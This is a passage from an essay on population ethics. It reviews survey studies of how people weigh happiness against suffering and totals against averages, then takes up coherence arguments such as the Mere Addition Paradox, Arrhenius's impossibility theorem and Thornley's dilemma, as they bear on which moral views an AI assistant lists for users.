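In the first experiment, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, participants said 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. A second group imagined that everyone in the world spent part of their life in each state, and on average said 75% of the time would have to be happy. Across both groups, the average was 1.5 standard deviations above 50%, a very large effect.

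This looks like strong evidence that people give suffering more weight than happiness, but torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. Let p be the share of happy people at which the world breaks even, h the intensity of the happy lives, s the intensity of the unhappy ones, and w the weight someone gives to suffering relative to equally intense happiness. Then

p × h = (1 − p) × w × s, so w × s/h = p/(1 − p).

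With p = 0.75, the right-hand side is 3. A participant who thinks the two experiences equally intense must be giving suffering triple weight, but one who thinks torture is three times as intense may be weighing suffering and happiness equally. Both participants would give the same answer.

In the next experiment, Caviola and colleagues therefore gave 356 people a symmetrical scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with very mild unhappiness at −1 and very mild happiness at +1. Each participant considered one of four combinations. The final column below shows the weight on suffering that the average answer would imply if mild lives are at 1, extreme lives are at 100, and participants took the scale literally.

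| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | d | Implied weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 1.11 | 2.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 0.46 | 162 |

The scale reduced the required share in the extreme case only from 76% to 72%. It paired each level of happiness with a level of suffering, but participants could still think that −100 was further from neutral than +100. The implied weights also show that participants weren't adding up happiness and suffering. Someone who weighed the two equally would accept a world where about 1% were blissful and the rest very mildly unhappy, yet the average participant wanted 62% to be blissful. Participants may mostly have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, adjusted somewhat for how intense the feelings were.

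In a third experiment, participants had to accept that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would be neutral overall for the person who had them. They still required 62% of people to be happy (d = 0.93), or each person to be happy 60% of the time (d = 0.77), which is roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. This is the paper's best evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as someone who weighed the two equally would.

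The question's wording may also have contributed. Stijn Bruers reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to David Reinstein's summary, Bruers suggests also asking what percentages would make the world overall *negative*. Someone might call a world positive only if at least 60% of its people are happy, negative only if at least 60% are unhappy, and neither in between. That person treats happiness and suffering alike, but would answer 60% to the original question.

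People seem to give suffering more weight when they imagine causing it. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. The sample is tiny, and reluctance to hurt someone is different from a judgement about which world is better. Caviola and colleagues also found in their own preliminary studies that people wanted a higher proportion of happiness when they had to create the population by pushing a button.

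### Adding one person

Two further experiments concerned neutrality and the Asymmetry. In the first, 157 people imagined a world of a million people at level 0 and rated the effect of adding one more, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 (d = 1.07) and 3.08 for adding someone at −100 (d = 0.75). These ratings were about equally far from the midpoint, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. Participants also rated adding a person at 0 as a slight improvement, at 4.23 (d = 0.35).

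The second experiment used 369 new participants and varied the size of the original population:

| Original population | Add someone at +100 | Add someone at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.64 (d = 1.41) | 2.38 (d = 1.51) |
| 10 billion people at 0 | 4.74 (d = 0.69) | 3.14 (d = 0.87) |

Fewer than 2% of participants chose the options saying that the question made no sense or that they didn't know. The result for the empty world matters because nobody else is there to benefit or suffer from the newcomer's company. The weaker response in the full world fits a variable-value view, although participants may simply have seen one more person as a small change among 10 billion.

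These results count against the claim that most people find happy additions neutral, but they don't show how many people do. That share matters more for uptake than the average response. An average of 4.74 could arise if 60% of participants chose "equally good" and the other 40% averaged 5.85. The Unjournal's anonymous second reviewer makes the general point that an average of differing moral positions may be a position nobody holds.

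The questions were also about which world is better. Someone who rated the happy addition at 7 could still agree with Narveson that no one has a duty to make it. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest people might think that creating a miserable person is forbidden, while creating a happy one is good but not required.

### Totals and averages

The remaining four experiments tested whether people care about total happiness, average happiness or both. In one, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size, one being ten times as large as the other. On the average view, neither is better. Participants slightly preferred the larger civilisation when everyone was happy (d = 0.23) and strongly preferred the smaller one when everyone was unhappy (d = 0.91). But their preference for more happy people depended on the numbers. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (mean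 5.12 on a seven-point scale), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (mean 3.71).

Participants' median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The researchers told participants to assume there would be no overpopulation or shortages, and excluded anyone who rejected this assumption. Several participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments, so some of the resistance to very large populations is probably a practical worry the instructions did not remove.

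In another experiment, where the populations compared had equal total happiness, participants strongly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 at 40 (d = 1.21). They also preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60. The paper gives d = 2.34 for the unhappy populations, but its mean and standard deviation imply about 1.5. When asked directly, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. The preference remained among those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly, so arithmetic errors don't fully explain it.

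Caviola and colleagues then asked 461 people to weigh total happiness against average happiness by comparing 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with various larger, less happy populations. They told half the participants to follow their first reaction and the other half to think hard and not trust that reaction blindly. In the table below, 1 means the small population is definitely better and 7 means the large one definitely is.

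| Larger population | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The total view favours the larger population in every row and the average view favours the smaller one. On average, participants sided with the total view at level 90 (d = 0.43) and with the average view at level 50 (d = 0.53). They still sided with the average view when the larger population was a billion people at level 50, with 500,000 times the total welfare of the small population (d = 0.38). Reflection moved answers slightly towards the total view. The instruction to reflect explained about 2% of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain.

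Participants as a group were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at welfare level 100 and 100,000 at 70. A critical-level view gives the same result if the critical level c is about 69.7. With that c, it also favours the large population at 90 and the small ones at 50, so it fits these answers better than the total view or the average view.

The fit breaks down in the final experiment, in which 482 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at 100 with one containing the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy. When giving their first reaction, participants tended to prefer the smaller civilisation if the extra people were at 10 or 50, and had no clear preference if they were at 90. A critical level near 70 would roughly predict this. But when the original 1,000 were at −100, participants tended to prefer the larger civilisation, whose extra 1,000 people were at −90. Those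 extra people make things much worse on any critical-level view with c at or above zero, and only the average favours including them.

On reflection, participants became somewhat more favourable to adding happy people (d = 0.30). For unhappy people the shift was smaller (d = 0.21) and not statistically significant, and the average answer still favoured adding them. Participants also answered a general question about whether it is good or bad to add new unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average. This time most answers were on the "bad" side. Among participants asked about unhappy populations, 35% gave this total-style answer to the general question after giving average-style answers to the specific comparisons.

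Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people combine the average and total views. Part of their evidence is that few participants chose the ends of the scale. When the extra people were at 10 or −10, 40% chose "much better" for the civilisation with the better average and 7% for the one with the better total. With the extra people at 90 or −90, the figures were 17% and 16%. But these shares don't measure how many people hold either view. Adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average only from 100 to 95, so someone who consistently holds the average view might choose "slightly better" for the smaller civilisation. Adding them at 10 lowers it to 55, which could justify "much better".

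Some answers may also reflect confusion about the scale. In the experiment with the larger, less happy populations, 159 of the 622 people recruited misunderstood what level 0 meant, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded these 159 people but got similar results with them included. The misunderstanding still matters for an assistant, since the total view depends on where zero is.

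### Whether a child's happiness is a reason

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) asked a question closer to one that a user might ask, about a couple with two children who were undecided about conceiving a third. Respondents, recruited online in the United States, classified possible facts about the decision as an ethical reason in favour, an ethical reason against, or irrelevant. These facts included that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and that the child would have an especially bad life, not worth living.

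| Facts that respondents considered relevant | First survey (232 people) | Second survey (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the happy and the miserable life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the miserable life (the Asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the happy life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

In the second survey, people could rate how strongly each fact counted, and some gave more weight to the miserable life. Their answers are compatible with a weaker Asymmetry like McMahan's.

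The order of the questions affected the answers. In the first survey, about 80% of people considered both facts relevant if they read about the miserable child first, compared with 68% if they read about the happy child first. Spears found this effect mainly among people who scored low on a short test made up of arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. He suggests that some people are drawn to the Asymmetry but drop it when they think more carefully.

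Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. A happy child might bring joy to the family, which would be a reason to have the child even if the Asymmetry were true. The couple may also have been hesitating because they feared that the child would be ill or unhappy. Learning that the child would be happy would remove that worry, and with only three answers available, respondents would probably have called this a reason in favour. Some respondents may also have had religious reasons for wanting people to have children.

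Aaron's most important objection is that, as in Thomas's version of the Asymmetry, a child's happiness might make up for the pain in its life without giving anyone a reason to create the child. A respondent who thought so had no suitable answer to choose. Spears's 74% could therefore include people who hold one of the more sophisticated person-affecting views.

Spears had tested the worry about the family in a further survey by telling half the respondents that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference. Aaron replies that the couple might not know this, and might still worry about neglecting duties to their existing children. He also notes that Spears ran this check on a different version of the question, in which each respondent saw a single quality of life between 0 and 10. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, no more than about 47% of respondents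 to that version counted even the best possible life as a reason in favour, whereas 78% or 79% in the original surveys had counted a happy life as relevant.

In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that his paper almost certainly does not contain the true share of people who find the Asymmetry plausible. But he points out that an intuition is supposed to come before theory, so if people need careful philosophical distinctions to detect the Asymmetry in themselves, it is hard to call it a widely shared intuition. He adds that Aaron doesn't address the evidence that reflection reduces support for the Asymmetry.

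This is a good reply to philosophers who defend the Asymmetry by appealing to common sense. It is less helpful to someone compiling an option list, who needs to know roughly how many people would accept the Asymmetry after hearing it explained. The surveys don't establish this. If a developer required 15% support, the surveys wouldn't even settle whether the strict Asymmetry qualifies, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 17% in the first survey and 10% to 20% in the second.

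### Choices that change who is born

Studies of the non-identity problem are relevant to whether ordinary people side with narrow or wide person-affecting views. For *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine Aeon in 2017 about the Zika virus, which can cause severe disabilities in a child whose mother catches it while pregnant. Participants read about two programmes that would cost the same and prevent the same number of cases. One would use mosquito repellent to protect children who were going to be born anyway, and the other would use contraception to let women delay pregnancy, so that different, healthy children were born later.

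Participants preferred repellent to contraception by 52% to 37%, but mostly for reasons unrelated to identity, such as a belief that contraception would restrict women's freedom. After reading an explanation of the non-identity problem, 135 people mentioned it in their written comments. Of these, 116 said it didn't affect their choice and 14 said it was decisive. Most participants also thought a policy of using up natural resources now, which would leave future people worse off, was wrong and harmful, even though those people would not exist without the policy.

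This appears to favour the total view and wide person-affecting views over narrow ones. But as Doolabh and colleagues recognise, some participants may have misunderstood the problem, and others may have been thinking of the harm pollution would do to people alive now. The sample was also unusual, since half had a graduate degree and a fifth had already read about the problem.

Experiments with money have given conflicting results. In Kopec and Bruner's *No Harm Done?* (2022), participants divided a dollar between themselves and someone else. In one version, the amount they gave also determined which of eleven people received it, so no recipient could complain that a different choice would have given them more. Participants behaved more selfishly in that version. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, ran a partial replication and found no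 such difference. Their participants also generally rejected practical arguments that relied on non-identity. The results of the money experiments do not transfer easily to population ethics, because all eleven possible recipients already exist.

Samples from outside the United States would be especially useful, since attitudes to family size and to what makes life worth living may vary a lot between countries. Only 44% of participants in the Aeon survey were North American, but magazine readers who like philosophy are a poor guide to the views of their countries. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota cite a survey across eleven countries in which most people supported preventing harm to future generations, but someone could support that while denying that there is any reason to create happy people. Reinstein recommends repeating Caviola and colleagues' experiments around the world, and reports that he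 searched for follow-ups and found none.

### Using uptake to choose the options

Judgements that change with the wording are a weak basis for a reference set. The same participants could favour adding people at −90 when comparing two civilisations and oppose it when asked in general terms, and a developer would have to decide which answer to count. Bruers expects judgements about adding people to depend also on which other populations are available. Someone who prefers L to S might change their mind on seeing a third outcome, with a thousand islanders at level 1. None of these studies shows that people accept a complete theory, because none checked whether the same people's judgements match the theory across a wide range of cases.

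There is still a good case for considering uptake. Most of the assistant's users are members of the public, and a list based only on specialists' opinions could leave out the consideration that a user finds most natural. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that where experts reasonably disagree, policy should take account of what the public thinks. The argument is stronger for an option list than for a policy, because listing a popular view doesn't impose it on anyone.

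Uptake among ordinary people most clearly supports adding the average view. Few specialists support it, but ordinary people often make judgments that fit it, and might well say that a small, happy community is better than a large, mediocre one. Uptake also supports listing a moderate negative view that still counts happiness. There is some support for a compromise between the total and average views, although no one has shown that people want Ng's formula in particular. The total view would stay on the list, since people tend to think that adding a happy person makes the world better.

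A preference for a moderate population is harder to classify. If it comes from a fear of overcrowding, the assistant should discuss whether the island would be overcrowded, and doesn't need to list another moral view.

A strict uptake test would remove critical-range views, geometrism, the Saturation View and the detailed theories of Meacham and Bader, none of which has any measured following. It would probably also remove views on which adding even a miserable person is neutral, and whether it removed the strict Asymmetry would depend on the threshold. But people can't adopt a theory they have never encountered, and no one has surveyed them about most of these views. The answers that fitted a critical level of about 70 came from people who had probably never heard of critical levels. Low measured uptake is therefore a poor reason to drop a view that has other support.

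The surveys are also useful for deciding what to tell people about the listed views. If an islander likes the average view because it favours S, the assistant should mention that the same view can favour adding people whose lives are full of suffering. Many people who agree with the average view in a particular comparison reject that implication when asked about it directly.

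## Internal coherence

Someone who favours adding people at −90 in one survey question and opposes it in another gives answers that don't fit together. A developer might hold the views on an option list to a higher standard and leave out any that lack *coherence*. This test seems more neutral than standing or uptake, since it doesn't depend on who holds a view. But "coherent" can mean at least four things, and under some of those meanings the test would exclude views that specialists take seriously.

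### Four meanings of "coherent"

At a minimum, a view must not contradict itself, because someone could use a contradiction to justify any advice. Broome's argument about neutrality showed that nobody can consistently hold both that adding any happy person leaves the world exactly as good and that adding a happier person is better. Greaves calls the first claim "all but self-contradictory". Often, though, a contradiction rules out only one wording of a view, and Broome's argument does not rule out neutrality in the sense of incommensurability.

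A view can also rank outcomes in a cycle, with X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Philosophers usually rule this out by requiring betterness to be *transitive*, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. A cycle doesn't help someone who has to choose among all three, because whatever they choose, another option is better. A cycle should disqualify a view unless its holders add a rule for choosing.

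A *complete* view ranks every pair of outcomes, counting ties as rankings. The critical-range view is incomplete, and with a range from 0 to 20 it doesn't rank S and L. Its holders think this is the right result, so it would be odd to disqualify the view for this gap. Gaps count more heavily against a view when they include easy cases. Greaves describes a theory, defended by David Heyd, on which populations are comparable only if they contain exactly the same people. It implies that a future of bliss is no better than a future of hell if different people would live in each.

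Finally, some philosophers require that the verdict on two outcomes not depend on what else is available. Necessitarian views break this rule, but so do much less controversial ones. Suppose an islander with a critical range from 0 to 20 may choose either S or L, and then learns of a version of L in which everyone is 1 unit better off. L is now wrong, while S is still permissible. The economist Amartya Sen's principle Beta forbids this pattern. Thornley notes that such violations are defensible because they arise wherever a ranking is incomplete. Dependence on other options therefore counts against a view mainly when it has no sensible explanation.

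### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows how plausible judgements can form a cycle. Suppose the islanders have three options:

| Outcome | Original ten | Newcomers | Sum of welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 people at 50 | none | 500 | 50 |
| S+ | 10 people at 51 | 990 people at 1 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Z | 10 people at 2 | 990 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Population S has ten people at welfare level 50. S+ seems better than S, because those ten are better off and the 990 people added all have lives worth living. Z seems better than S+, because the same thousand people share a larger total equally, at level 2 each. But S seems better than Z, because the people in S have good lives and those in Z have lives barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, so anyone who accepts transitivity must give up at least one of them.

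In Parfit's original version, the first group gains nothing from the newcomers, and the claim is only that adding them doesn't make things worse, which philosophers call the *Mere Addition Principle*. This weaker claim still conflicts with the judgments that S is better than Z and that Z is better than S+. Together, those judgments imply that S is better than S+, so adding the newcomers did make things worse.

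| View | Ranking | Judgement it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Z, then S+, then S | S is better than Z |
| Average | S, then Z, then S+ | S+ is better than S |
| Critical-level, c = 5 | S (450), then Z (−3,000), then S+ (−3,500) | S+ is better than S |
| Variable-value, k = 0.99 | S (478), then Z (200), then S+ (150) | S+ is better than S |
| Geometrism, k = 0.99 | S+ (578), then S (478), then Z (200) | Z is better than S+ |
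| Critical-range, 0 to 20 | Z above S+, with S incommensurable to both | S+ is better than S, and S is better than Z |

The most common response is to deny that S+ is better than S. Greaves finds this puzzling, since the added people are glad to be alive and harm nobody. But according to Arrhenius, Parfit had doubts, expressed in their correspondence, about the Mere Addition Principle when the added people are much worse off than everyone else. A view that denies S+ is better than S can still rank Z above S. With a critical level of 1.2, for example, S+ is worse than S, but Z is the best of the three, with a value of 800 compared with 488 for S.

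The simple person-affecting view in the two-view answer implies all three judgements. Between S and S+, only the original ten count, because only they exist in both, and they are 10 units better off in S+. Between S+ and Z, everyone counts, and Z is better by 500 units. Between Z and S, only the ten count again, and they are 480 units better off in S. So although the view gave the islanders a clear answer about S and L, it leaves them with no best option among S, S+ and Z.

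People who hold this view need a rule for choosing among three or more options, and the available rules lead to different choices. A necessitarian counts only the original ten people and chooses S+, where each of them has a welfare of 51. A rule of minimising harm selects S, where people fall short of their best possible welfare by 10 units in total, compared with 990 in S+ and 490 in Z. One actualist rule permits an outcome only if no other outcome would be better for the people who exist in it. If never existing counts as zero welfare, that rule permits only Z.

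#### Denying transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin uses the paradox to argue that "better than" isn't transitive. According to *Is equality essentially comparative?* (Weber 2007), the argument's central premise is that how bad an inequality is can depend on which alternative it is compared with. The inequality in S+ may seem harmless compared with S, since it arises only because more people exist, but objectionable compared with Z, where the same people are equal. Weber rejects this view of equality, and so rejects the argument.

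Irene Bosco distinguishes two ways to challenge transitivity. Someone can point to an actual cycle or argue that different comparisons involve different relations, so transitivity doesn't apply. Greaves prefers a reading of Temkin close to the second, in which betterness depends on the available options. That reading avoids an outright cycle, but an islander would still need to know how to choose when S, S+ and Z are all available.

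### What the impossibility theorems prove

It would be natural to hope for a better theory that keeps all the attractive judgements. For several lists of such judgements, philosophers have proved that there is no such theory. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, observed that the earlier results relied on some version of the Mere Addition Principle, which is controversial. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaced it with weaker conditions, and also dropped the demand that a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. His theorem has five conditions:

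- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as giving one other person a slight gain.
- *Non-Elitism*: a slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to just below the top. For example, everyone living at 49 is at least as good as one person living at 50 and enough others at 10.
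- *Weak Non-Sadism*: there is some number of miserable lives, at some level of misery, such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many of those there are.
- *Weak Quality Addition*: whatever population exists already, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living.

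No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Arrhenius proves this by repeating small trade-offs between a few people until they add up to large ones that conflict with the remaining conditions. He assumes that the ranking is transitive but not that it is complete, so the theorem also applies to critical-range views, which leave some pairs of populations unranked. Some views avoid the theorem by denying that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living, but amended theorems about risky choices apply to those views too.

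The theorem doesn't prove that every view is inconsistent. The total view ranks populations by assigning each one a number, so its ranking has no cycles, contradictions or gaps, and how it ranks two outcomes never depends on a third. The same is true of the average view, critical-level views with a single level, variable-value views and geometrism.

Each of these views breaks at least one condition. The total view breaks Weak Quality Addition. Ten people at −100 plus 1,501 people at 1 have a total welfare of 501, more than the 500 of ten people at 50, and enough lives at 1 would outweigh any amount of torment. The average view breaks Weak Non-Sadism, as do critical-level views with a level above zero. Geometrism breaks Non-Elitism, because in a large population it gives almost no weight to the people far down the ranking.

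A developer who required a view to meet all five conditions would therefore have no views to present. Requiring only four would amount to choosing a view, because the total view passes if Weak Quality Addition is dropped, and a critical-level view passes if Weak Non-Sadism is dropped. Greaves describes the choice among theories as one of "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up", and philosophers disagree about that. She notes that every theorem in the literature she surveys requires a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, and that the total view satisfies all their other conditions. This is an advantage of the total view only for someone who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

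*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies results of this kind to AI. It describes how the principles together require a cycle of world states, each better than the next, and its subtitle suggests that a highly general AI system should not have a utility function (a single formula for scoring outcomes). The theorems give this advice only limited support. Greaves reports that parallel theorems hold for what people ought to choose, so a system that never scores outcomes would also have to give up some plausible principle.

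### Thornley's dilemma for person-affecting views

Person-affecting views are the hardest test of coherence as a criterion, because they have many defenders but no agreed way of handling choices among three or more options. In a March 2024 Global Priorities Institute paper, Thornley argues that every possible view of this kind has an implausible implication. He defines them as views on which, all else equal, people may create someone with a good life but don't have to, so his argument doesn't assume that outcomes have a ranking.

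#### Narrow views

Suppose someone can create Amy at level 1 or a different person, Bobby, at level 100. Narrow views permit either choice. In the case Thornley calls *Expanded Non-Identity*, there is another option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | not created |
| Bobby alone | not created | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view might still permit creating Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, add only a person with a good life, and leave the two equally well off. A defender might reply that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is harm only in a technical sense, like giving a stranger £10 when you could have given £11. And if this harm matters, it is a reason to create Bobby alone, since creating Amy alone does nothing for Bobby.

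Alternatively, the view might permit creating both. This would leave Bobby 90 units worse off than if he were created alone, in order to add Amy with a mediocre life. Even the total view, which critics often accuse of sacrificing particular people to create more people, forbids this, because total welfare would be 20 instead of 100.

The remaining possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible option. Creating Amy alone was permissible before, so adding the new option has made it wrong, even though the new option is itself wrong to choose. Thornley calls this *Losers Can Dislodge Winners*. He compares it to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. This result is stranger than the earlier change from L to a better version of L, because the new option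 there was a good one.

According to Thornley, Horton's theory permits creating Amy alone, and Podgorski's permits creating both Amy and Bobby. Horton's verdict is harder to accept if the example sets both people's welfare at 20, and Podgorski's is harder to accept if it sets both at 2.

#### Wide views

Wide views require creating Bobby in the original choice, so they can require it in the expanded one without any reversal. Thornley's case against them uses two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at 1, and pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby at 100. If someone has tied the levers together, the only options are Amy alone and Bobby alone, and wide views forbid pulling them. In *Two-Shot Non-Identity* the levers are separate. The agent decides about the left lever first and then, with that choice fixed, about the right one. Thornley makes three assumptions:

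1. If pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together, it is wrong when they are separate.
2. Pulling the left lever isn't wrong.
3. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever doesn't depend on whether the agent has already pulled the left one.

The first two assumptions imply that an agent who has created Amy must not pull the right lever, and the third implies the same for an agent who hasn't. So the agent must create Bobby in either case, but person-affecting views never require anyone to create a happy person when all else is equal.

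A defender of a wide view has to reject one of these assumptions. If it matters whether the levers are tied, people are allowed to do in two steps what they must not do in one, even though the number of steps makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. Real parents can often have one child now and another later, so their situation is more like the separate levers. A view that is more permissive when the levers are separate may no longer require the island couple to wait for the child at 60.

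If pulling the left lever is wrong, then creating Amy is wrong because it might lead to her existing alone. This is hard to believe when Amy would have a welfare level of 99. The same reasoning would also forbid people from having children until they could give a child the best life they could ever provide.

If the agent's past matters, a friend who asks whether to have a child would first have to say how well off their earlier children are. Someone with a child at welfare level 40 might be required to have another at 60. Someone who once declined to have a child at 100 might be forbidden to have one at 90, even though that child would have a wonderful life.

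*Couldn't Be Happier* (2025) also raises a worry about the intuition behind wide views, which is that people have a moral reason to create someone with a great life instead of someone else with a good one.

### Letting permissibility depend on the options

One can reply to Thornley by accepting that what people may do depends on their other options, and explaining why. Morgenbesser's order sounds absurd because the availability of cherry pie gives him no reason to prefer blueberry to apple. In the case of Amy and Bobby, a narrow view does give a reason. On that view, creating both is wrong because it leaves Bobby 90 units worse off, and creating Amy at 1 becomes wrong because she could now have had 10.

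Thornley asks for whose sake the agent must then create Bobby instead. It isn't for Amy's sake, because she would never exist. The explanation can also have implausible implications. Suppose a couple can either have no children or have twins, and must divide their attention so that one twin has a welfare of 100 and the other 99. Whichever twin has 99 could have had 100. If that is a reason against creating the twins, and their happiness is no reason in favour, the couple should have no children. This objection is serious for minimising harm, but less serious for views on which a child's happiness can justify creating the child.

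The economist Partha Dasgupta's approach suggests a more systematic procedure in two steps:

1. Discard any outcome that is worse than another available outcome with the same number of people.
2. Among the outcomes left, choose the one that is best for the people who exist in all of them.

On the island, the procedure discards S+ because Z is better for the same thousand people. It then chooses S over Z because the original ten have 50 each in S and only 2 in Z. In Expanded Non-Identity, it discards Amy alone because Bobby alone is better and also contains one person. Bobby exists in both remaining options and does better alone, so the agent should create only him. Adding a wrong option has not made a permissible one wrong, because the procedure already forbids creating Amy alone when Bobby is the only alternative. A narrower version, which discards an outcome only if another is better for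 exactly the same people, would permit all three options.

The procedure is fragile, however. If Z had 1,001 people at 2, S+ would survive the first step, and the procedure would choose S+ because it is best for the original ten. It is hard to see why one extra person among a thousand should matter so much. A possible repair is to discard any outcome that both the total and average views rank below the same alternative. Z then eliminates S+ whether Z has 1,000 people or 1,001, and the islanders should stay at S. But some people who hold person-affecting views will dislike this repair because it relies partly on impersonal theories.

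In the two-lever case, a defender could judge the agent's whole plan in advance. Planning to create only Amy is wrong while it is still possible to create only Bobby. Once Amy exists, creating only Bobby is no longer possible, and the agent may decline to create him. This fits the idea that parents should think ahead. But an agent who creates Amy, intends to create Bobby and then changes their mind does nothing wrong at the second lever, and still ends up creating only Amy, which wide views were meant to prevent. Thornley also doubts that intentions can make an act wrong, especially intentions about creating people, which person-affecting views tend to treat as morally neutral.

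### Denying that there is an impartial ranking

Other defenders think the search for a complete theory is a mistake. Greaves recounts that Narveson called a preference for more or fewer people "a matter of taste". Someone with this outlook might care mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway, and accept only a few limits on creating others. They could reject any choice made without concern for the people it creates, even if they have no theory of which new population is best.

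Such a view might imply that the island couple should wait a few months for the child at 60 units, because waiting is easy and having the child at 40 units would be careless. If they had to wait fifteen years, they could reasonably have the child at 40. An impartial ranking of the two outcomes would be the same in both cases, apart from the burden on the parents. On this outlook, the 20-unit difference and the effort of waiting are separate considerations with no fixed exchange rate between them.

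This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that person-affecting views don't rank every population. It is a weaker reply to Thornley, whose cases concern what people may do. Anyone choosing between Amy, Bobby and both still needs to know which options are permissible, and every answer consistent with a narrow view has one of the three problems. The defender can say these problems are tolerable in a morality of limits, where an odd verdict in a rare case doesn't undermine a whole theory of value. Someone who expects ethics to be systematic will find this unsatisfying.

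None of this seems a strong enough reason to remove person-affecting views from an option list. Thornley shows that each of them has a drawback, as Arrhenius does for rankings of populations. Thornley judges the drawbacks serious enough to reject the views, but a well-informed person could disagree without contradicting themselves.

### Whether the assistant takes a side

Checking views for coherence can still improve a list. An assistant should not offer the view that adding a happy person always leaves the world exactly as good. It also should not offer the simple person-affecting view as a guide to S, S+ and Z without a rule for choosing among them. In both cases the assistant can keep the view and correct the wording.

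The assistant can also tell the islanders about each view's unwelcome implications. Someone drawn to the total view should know that enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any amount of torment, and someone drawn to a person-affecting view should know that adding an option they would never choose may change which of the other options are permissible. The assistant should do this for every view on the list, because if it gave only Thornley's cases, the islanders might think that the total view had no comparable problem.

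If the assistant excluded every view incompatible with transitivity, it would be taking a side against Temkin. Most philosophers accept transitivity, but he has argued against it at length, and calling his view incoherent assumes what he disputes. The assistant could instead require only that a view specify which of their actual options the islanders may choose. A view with a cycle can meet this requirement if it includes a rule for choosing, and so can an incomplete view that permits several options.

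Even this requirement isn't completely neutral. Some people think that in some tragic situations every option is wrong, and they would object to a test that excludes such verdicts. But the assistant can justify the requirement without claiming to know which theory of value is right, because the islanders asked what to do. If they asked only which outcome is better, the assistant could report Temkin's answer, including the cycle, and explain that it doesn't settle which outcome to choose.

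## How finely to divide the views

An assistant that has chosen which views to present still has to decide whether to list similar views separately or group them into one option. It could give the islanders a single person-affecting option or half a dozen versions of it. The *granularity* of an option list is how finely it divides the views. Standing, uptake and coherence don't determine which granularity to use, because a view can pass all three tests either way.

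### What a coarse list loses

The two-view list gives only one reason for staying, though it looks complete because it contains both verdicts on S and L. The average view and high critical-level views supply other reasons. An islander who sees only the two-view list and finds the person-affecting reason unconvincing may think that growth is the only option left.

A coarse list can also omit a verdict. In outcome M, where two of the twenty newcomers would be miserable, the total view favours adding them all and a purely neutral person-affecting view permits either choice. If the list contains only these two views, the islanders won't learn from it that adding the two miserable people might be wrong, although very hard person-affecting views forbid it. Someone who measured coverage by families of views would still count the person-affecting family as fully covered.

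### What a fine list distorts

A reader with no opinion about the views may divide their belief evenly among the entries. Splitting one view into four can then change the verdict, as it did in the earlier island example. The total view gets 1/2 of the belief on the two-view list but only 1/5 on a list with four rivals. That is below the 1/4 it needs to prevail, even if the longer list contains no argument against it.

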